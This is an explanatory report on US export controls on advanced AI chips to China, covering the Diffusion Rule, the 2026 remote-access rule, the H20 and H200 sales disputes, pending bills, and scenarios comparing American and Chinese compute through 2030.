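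Universal status came with limits on where a company could put its AI compute. The company had to keep at least 75% in the first group of countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country in the second. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American operator with one million H100 equivalents would have had to keep at least 750,000 in the first group, including at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed the other 250,000 in the second group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. Heim believed that the existing distribution of compute met the 50% and 75% minimums and that the purpose was to keep it that way.

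### The arguments over the rule

Critics first complained about the rule's burden. The Republican senator Ted Cruz predicted that it might end American dominance in AI, and the European Commission objected that it split the EU's single market between two groups. Heim replied in *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025) that most countries had never planned to build a cluster of 100,000 chips and would notice little change, and that some would have less paperwork. Since October 2023, every shipment to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed an export licence, under conditions negotiated in private, whereas the new rule's conditions were public. Egan agreed about the practical effects but thought the insult mattered too, because Washington was openly telling sovereign countries that it would determine the future of AI. She also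 doubted that BIS, which was short of money, could enforce such a large system.

The rule favoured the big American clouds, as Heim acknowledged. He thought this was in America's interest because he trusted Microsoft to run a data centre in the Emirates more than he trusted a local company. He admitted that new and smaller providers would struggle with the security requirements. The 7% limit also favoured larger operators, since a universal operator with a million H100 equivalents could build a cluster of 70,000 in Brazil, while one with 100,000 could build only 7,000. Goodrich wondered whether a small cloud company in Nepal would ever get through the approval process, but he also questioned whether some governments should spend $5–10 billion on AI data centres at all.

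Schneider found it odd that Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not support a rule that might remove many of their competitors. Goodrich answered that no industry welcomes a new regulator, and recalled that carmakers had opposed seat belts. Heim suspected that companies were protesting more loudly than usual because a new administration was about to take over and might drop the rule. Microsoft had said it was confident it could comply, though.

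Another worry was that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap. Heim found only two models in Epoch's database of AI models that were trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. The database held some 700 or 800 models but recorded the hardware for only about 250 or 260, and training hardware is little evidence of which chips are used only to run models. Goodrich said nobody had found a large data centre outside China running on Chinese chips, and that Huawei could not even meet demand at home. This was good evidence about 2025, when Chinese firms had few chips to export, but weaker evidence about the future. Heim accepted this limitation. He thought the policy was most likely to fail if officials assumed that what was true in 2025 would stay true, and he wanted someone to check again every six months or every year.

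Heim criticised the first group as too rigid because the rule did not set out how a country could join it. The rule also did very little to limit remote access, so a Chinese company could still use a data centre in Malaysia from its offices in Beijing. Verified operators would have had to maintain a relationship with BIS. Heim hoped that they would check their customers and that regulators could gradually shift their attention from chips, which people can smuggle, to the use of computing power.

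Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. It is therefore unknown whether the caps would have slowed the diversion of chips or driven customers to Huawei.

### The rules in force in December 2026

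US law treats a Chinese company that owns chips abroad differently from one that rents them. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is. On paper, this closed the gap Miller had noticed with Alibaba's foreign data centres. The Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, but did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

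The guidance did not prevent Chinese companies from renting chips owned by Malaysian or Singaporean companies. The Singaporean company Bitdeer owns a data centre under construction in Johor, Malaysia, that may serve the Chinese company Tencent, according to a *New York Times* investigation described in *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on such rentals, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another embargoed country. The same applies if a data centre begins to serve such customers after it receives the chips. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence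 or face restrictions on future exports. BIS will decide on applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is far below what a frontier laboratory uses for training. With cooling and other equipment, 760 H100s draw about one megawatt, a tiny fraction of Malaysia's three gigawatts of new capacity.

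The low threshold makes order-splitting harder but does not prevent it, because it applies only to a single data centre or to a group of linked data centres that work together. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would apparently stay below the threshold at each site while using 7,000 chips in total. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could serve many users. The rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. This requirement resembles the customer checks of July 2023, and shell companies pose the same problem for it.

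Recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer uses the chips for, which is the hardest of Heim's three questions. ByteDance could truthfully say that TikTok needs chips for recommendations, but the same chips could train a language model when they are idle.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion especially likely. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule but keeps the preference for American operators that smaller cloud companies had resented.

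According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, rather than BIS itself. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have a stake in that dispute. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the text.

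### The bills before Congress

The November rule regulates chip exports, and BIS describes its new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. Heim had noted when discussing the Diffusion Rule that moving a chip within the United States is not an export. It may therefore still be legal for a Chinese developer to rent chips in Arizona, which was Heim's original example from 2023.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for remote access and punish violations, as it does for exports, if the use of a product could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS would still have to decide which customers and how much compute to cover.

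The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the month before. The research group IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. If so, a provider might escape the controls by changing the kind of service it sells.

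The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). By then lawmakers were adding three other measures on chips to the annual defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on Fox News on 15 November, the day BIS announced the rule his department had helped to write, that the government already had all the rules it needed and only had to enforce them. In December, Tim Scott nevertheless backed three export-control bills, giving them the last approval they needed to join the defence bill, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

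## The H20 dispute and where to set the limits on chips sold to China

In August 2025, Heim, Miller and Schneider met again on ChinaTalk to discuss where to set the limits that inspections and customer checks enforce. The H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China, prompted the discussion. President Trump had just cleared it for sale, four months after his administration banned it.

### Chips built to fit the limits

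Once a government publishes a performance limit, a chip designer can build the best product that stays just below it. The October 2022 controls required a licence only for chips that reached both a limit on data exchange and a total processing performance of 4,800. The A100 scores 4,992, just above the second limit. Nvidia's A800 and H800 didn't need a licence because their slower links kept them below the data-exchange limit.

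In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also set a second limit at 2,400 for all but the least densely built chips. Nvidia released the H20 a few months later. The chip performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368.

The new rule did not restrict how fast a chip could read its memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the best high-bandwidth memory (HBM) available. HBM comes in stacks that sit beside the processor, and the H20 has six, one more than the H100.

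| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8.0 |

Memory speed matters most for inference. A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 57 times. A single user would therefore get a slightly faster answer from the H20, even though it can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second. In training, the chip processes a lot of text each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed is the limit.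 A training run of 10²⁵ operations in six months would need about 1,700 H100s or about 11,000 H20s.

The H20's advantage shrinks when it serves many people at once, because it can read the model's weights once for all of them. With weights stored as 8-bit numbers, an H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed at roughly 37 simultaneous users and an H100 at about 300. Memory speed matters more again when answers are long, because the chip must keep rereading each user's text so far and can't share that work between users. Heim said the H20 had only become more useful since models began to reason at length. Developers also use these reasoning models to write training material for the next generation, so it is hard to write a rule that restricts only training.

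### The ban and the 15% deal

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 with an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a company without writing a new rule. According to press reports that Heim cited, the letter covered chips with a memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second or more. Heim considered the ban a big success. In July the administration said it would let sales resume, and in August it granted licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Jensen Huang had talked him down. Trump also called the H20 obsolete and said he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with its performance cut by 30 to 50%.

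Schneider mentioned a projection of $15 billion a year in sales to China. The government's share would be $2.25 billion, about fifty times the extra technology budget that CSIS had recommended for BIS. He suggested spending the money on drones for Taiwan or on tracking smuggled chips. Heim would have accepted H20 sales in exchange for a real security concession from China, but he didn't think money was one.

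### The case for selling

Miller said that both sides wanted the United States to lead in AI but disagreed about how. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to get China addicted to American technology. Most Chinese developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to Huawei means rewriting and debugging them for chips that overheat and have immature software. As long as developers can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei gets less revenue and fewer users to find its faults. Heim granted that Huawei's software would be worse with fewer users. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* opposes this argument for selling to China but summarises a broader version, in which the controls also leave American chipmakers less money for research and provoke China to restrict rare earths.

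The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that selling chips to China reduces the risk of war over Taiwan. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there, so China would lose more from an attack that stopped the factories if it depended on those chips.

Heim added that AI chips improve so fast that nobody will care about the H20 in five or six years. If AI does not become decisive before then, he argued, the United States can take the money now and stop selling later.

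### The case against

Heim found that last argument fair but thought AI could be a very big deal within three or four years, when the chips would be most useful. His work was to reduce national security risks, and he saw no long-term benefit large enough to justify this one. Schneider added that the Chinese military would want the chips too. *Business Insider* had reported on a public tender in which part of the military sought H20s, and Schneider thought it preposterous to suggest that the Chinese government could not use data centres on its own territory.

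Heim doubted that selling Nvidia chips to China would hold back Huawei. China treats its own chip industry as an existential priority, and demand for phone processors drives its factories to improve whether or not anyone orders AI chips. He thought moving away from Nvidia's CUDA software would take a one-time effort, as it had for Google when it switched to its own chips. Chinese cloud companies were already buying Huawei's Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's because Washington might cut off their Nvidia supply again. He compared Nvidia to Volkswagen, which made a lot of money in China without stopping the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

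Miller was less certain about the buyers. An executive at Alibaba whose job is to build a good data centre has strong reasons to prefer Nvidia, and might buy some Ascends for show and leave them unused. There was little hard data on this. But the addiction argument depends on buyers trusting the supply, and the April ban gave them good reason not to. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argued that the 2022 controls had already intensified China's drive for self-reliance, and that renewed sales could not simply reverse this.

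Schneider guessed that a Chinese leader deciding what to do about Taiwan would rank AI chips about twelfth among the things to consider, behind matters such as the state of the army and the likelihood of American intervention. An American lead in AI might even deter an attack. Miller pointed out that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China go into phones and computers, which the controls don't affect. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was also still using its best production lines for phone chips, which suggested that Beijing did not think it was in a desperate race for AI. Heim accepted Thompson's argument only "on the margin".

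Selling chips to China also brings Nvidia customers but gives American AI companies stronger Chinese competitors. Yet among those companies, Miller had noticed strong public opposition only from Anthropic. Citing private conversations, Heim said the others kept quiet because they depended on Nvidia for chips, whereas Anthropic was moving to chips from Google and Amazon.

### How many chips and how good

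Heim cared more about the number of chips than about their quality. "If I could ask for one thing, please reduce the quantity," he said. Lutnick had put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while Nvidia was projected to sell China a million H20s. American companies were producing about 10 million AI chips that year.

Heim's five-to-one ratio is only a rough comparison because it counts chips, and H20s and Ascends have different strengths. A million H20s have about as much processing power as 200,000 Ascend 910Cs or 150,000 H100s. They have six times the memory bandwidth of those Ascends, or as much as 1.2 million H100s. If every Ascend was a 910C, the H20 sales would have roughly doubled China's new supply for training in 2025 and multiplied its new supply for inference by about seven. The ratio therefore overstates the effect on training and understates the effect on inference.

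He was also unimpressed by Trump's idea of a reduced Blackwell. Chips improve by large multiples from one generation to the next, so one that loses 15 to 50% of its performance still belongs to the same generation. He said it would have to be something like seven times worse to make a real difference. A B200 with half its processing power would still score 18,000, more than an H100 and nearly four times the 2023 limit. Heim estimated that a trimmed B200 would be two or three times as good as Huawei's chip. The specifications suggest 1.5 to 2.5 times the processing power, which is slightly lower but does little to strengthen the case for selling the trimmed chip.

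### Renting chips and keeping back the tools

Heim proposed letting the Chinese rent computing power, as the law then allowed, from American clouds or the large data centre planned in the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia would still sell the chips, a company like Microsoft would also earn money, and the provider could cut off a customer linked to the military. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* supports his point about control, arguing that it is nearly impossible to check who uses chips once they are in China.

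Renting chips gives less leverage over training than over inference. A Chinese laboratory that loses access while serving users has to find other chips, but one that has finished training a model can keep it. Rented chips also add to a rival's compute while the contract lasts, so the proposal does not satisfy anyone concerned mainly with how much compute the rival has in total. The November 2026 rule on remote access lets BIS approve or refuse chips for large overseas rentals case by case, which is close to what Heim wanted if BIS approves a reasonable number.

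Heim thought that selling finished chips was a smaller mistake than selling the means to make them. He said that if he were running China, he would ask for HBM before H20s. The United States had banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024, and by August 2025 Chinese negotiators had reportedly asked for the ban to end. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made competitive HBM. Chinese companies were reportedly starting trial production of HBM3, an older generation than the one Nvidia was using. With imported memory, Huawei could build better Ascend chips and sell them abroad too. Heim suspected that a good deal of HBM was being smuggled into China, but having to smuggle it at least made it harder to get.

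He thought it even more important to restrict ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because a chip loses its value within a few years, while a factory with such a machine can keep producing better chips. Miller noted that American policy seemed to be moving towards these priorities, with looser rules for AI chips and continued controls on the tools. Heim agreed that if some controls had to be loosened, those on finished chips should go first.

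### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20 and faster memory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports the official view of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

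The conditions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This time BIS set the limit to fit the MI325X, which scores 20,800 according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

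The rule covers only products already on sale in the United States, which makes it harder to design a new chip for these limits. It also limits quantity, which Heim had wanted. China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received. That rules out a chip made only for China, since it would have no American sales, but the permitted number rises with American sales. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. Their processing power would equal that of more than three million H20s.

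Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips enter the United States before going on to China, and the American government collects its fee as an import tariff. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* doubts that this arrangement would hold up in court and estimates that it might raise about $6.75 billion.

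The Chinese recipient must check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries. These requirements depend on companies that BIS cannot easily inspect. Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter.

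### Beijing's obstruction

Chinese authorities had begun to discourage purchases of the H20 by the summer of 2025. China's planning agency had set an efficiency goal of 0.5 trillion operations per second per watt, and the H20 reaches 0.37 trillion. Heim said the chip was inefficient for training but much more efficient than Huawei's for inference. The security ministry warned of spying through foreign chips, and state television discussed possible backdoors.

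Miller saw three possible motives: real fear of spying, a wish to protect Huawei's market, and pressure on Nvidia to lobby for more concessions in Washington. Schneider put more weight on bargaining, since Americans would find it easier to justify selling the chips if China appeared not to want them. He did not expect the warnings to stop Alibaba from buying.

He was right about the demand but underestimated Beijing. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most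 of which had to stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On the mainland, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than six million yuan. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give Chinese chips priority for inference. Beijing has been stricter than Heim, who had said that in its place he would let Huawei sell everything it could make and meet the rest of the demand with Nvidia chips.

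Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. Given that revenue, the estimate of 600,000 H200s in the reported stockpile looks much too high, unless most of them came through other channels. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s. Buying 600,000 for that sum would mean a price of $4,000 each.

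Miller warned in 2025 that Nvidia might win approval in Washington but fail in Beijing, which is roughly what happened. Heim's comparison with Intel also looks sound. Intel is still allowed to sell processors in China, but its share has fallen as the government favours domestic products, and he expected the same for Nvidia. By August 2026, James described Chinese-made chips as having cornered the market. Huawei's volume is still far below that of the United States, however. Feith cites an estimate for 2026 equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States.

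Heim had also predicted that Nvidia's next chip needing no licence would probably replace HBM with GDDR, the cheaper memory in graphics cards, to keep memory bandwidth below 1.4 terabytes per second. The RTX PRO 5500, which complies with the export rules, has 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of these cards for over $35 billion, as BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports.

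This order illustrates Heim's point about quantity. The limits for unlicensed chips apply to each card, however many a customer buys. Three million cards just below a score of 4,800 would have the processing power of about 900,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. For now, Nvidia's production is the tighter limit. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may be able to fill only 5 to 10% of the orders.

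The main disagreement of August 2025 remains untested because too few H200s reached Chinese companies to show whether a plentiful supply would weaken Huawei, or how much it would help China's AI industry and military.

### Bargaining or enforcement

Schneider had said that personal relations around Trump might change policy more than any estimate of Huawei's output. In November 2026 Huang resigned amid allegations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and within days the administration restricted remote access. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers what Washington might do next and compares the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms.

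In its first scenario, Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from the big American cloud companies, much as Heim had proposed. The American advantage peaks at seven to one in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five to one, or to three to one if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. In the second scenario, Washington withdraws the H200 licences and enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access, which makes the advantage in 2027 twelve to one instead of six to one. By 2030 it reaches seventeen to one if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to five to one if it grows quickly.

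Compared with bargaining, strict enforcement therefore cuts Chinese compute in 2030 from about 20% of the American total to 6% if China's factories do badly, and from 33% to 20% if they do well. China has about 20% under both strict enforcement with strong production and bargaining with weak production, which supports Heim's view that memory and chipmaking tools matter more than finished chips.

How much these ratios matter depends on timing, which Heim left open. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, so a lead in compute over the next few years could be decisive. Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress and fear that controls will only speed up China's search for alternatives. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely course is a muddled one between its two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and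 Trump's advisers keep gaining and losing influence.
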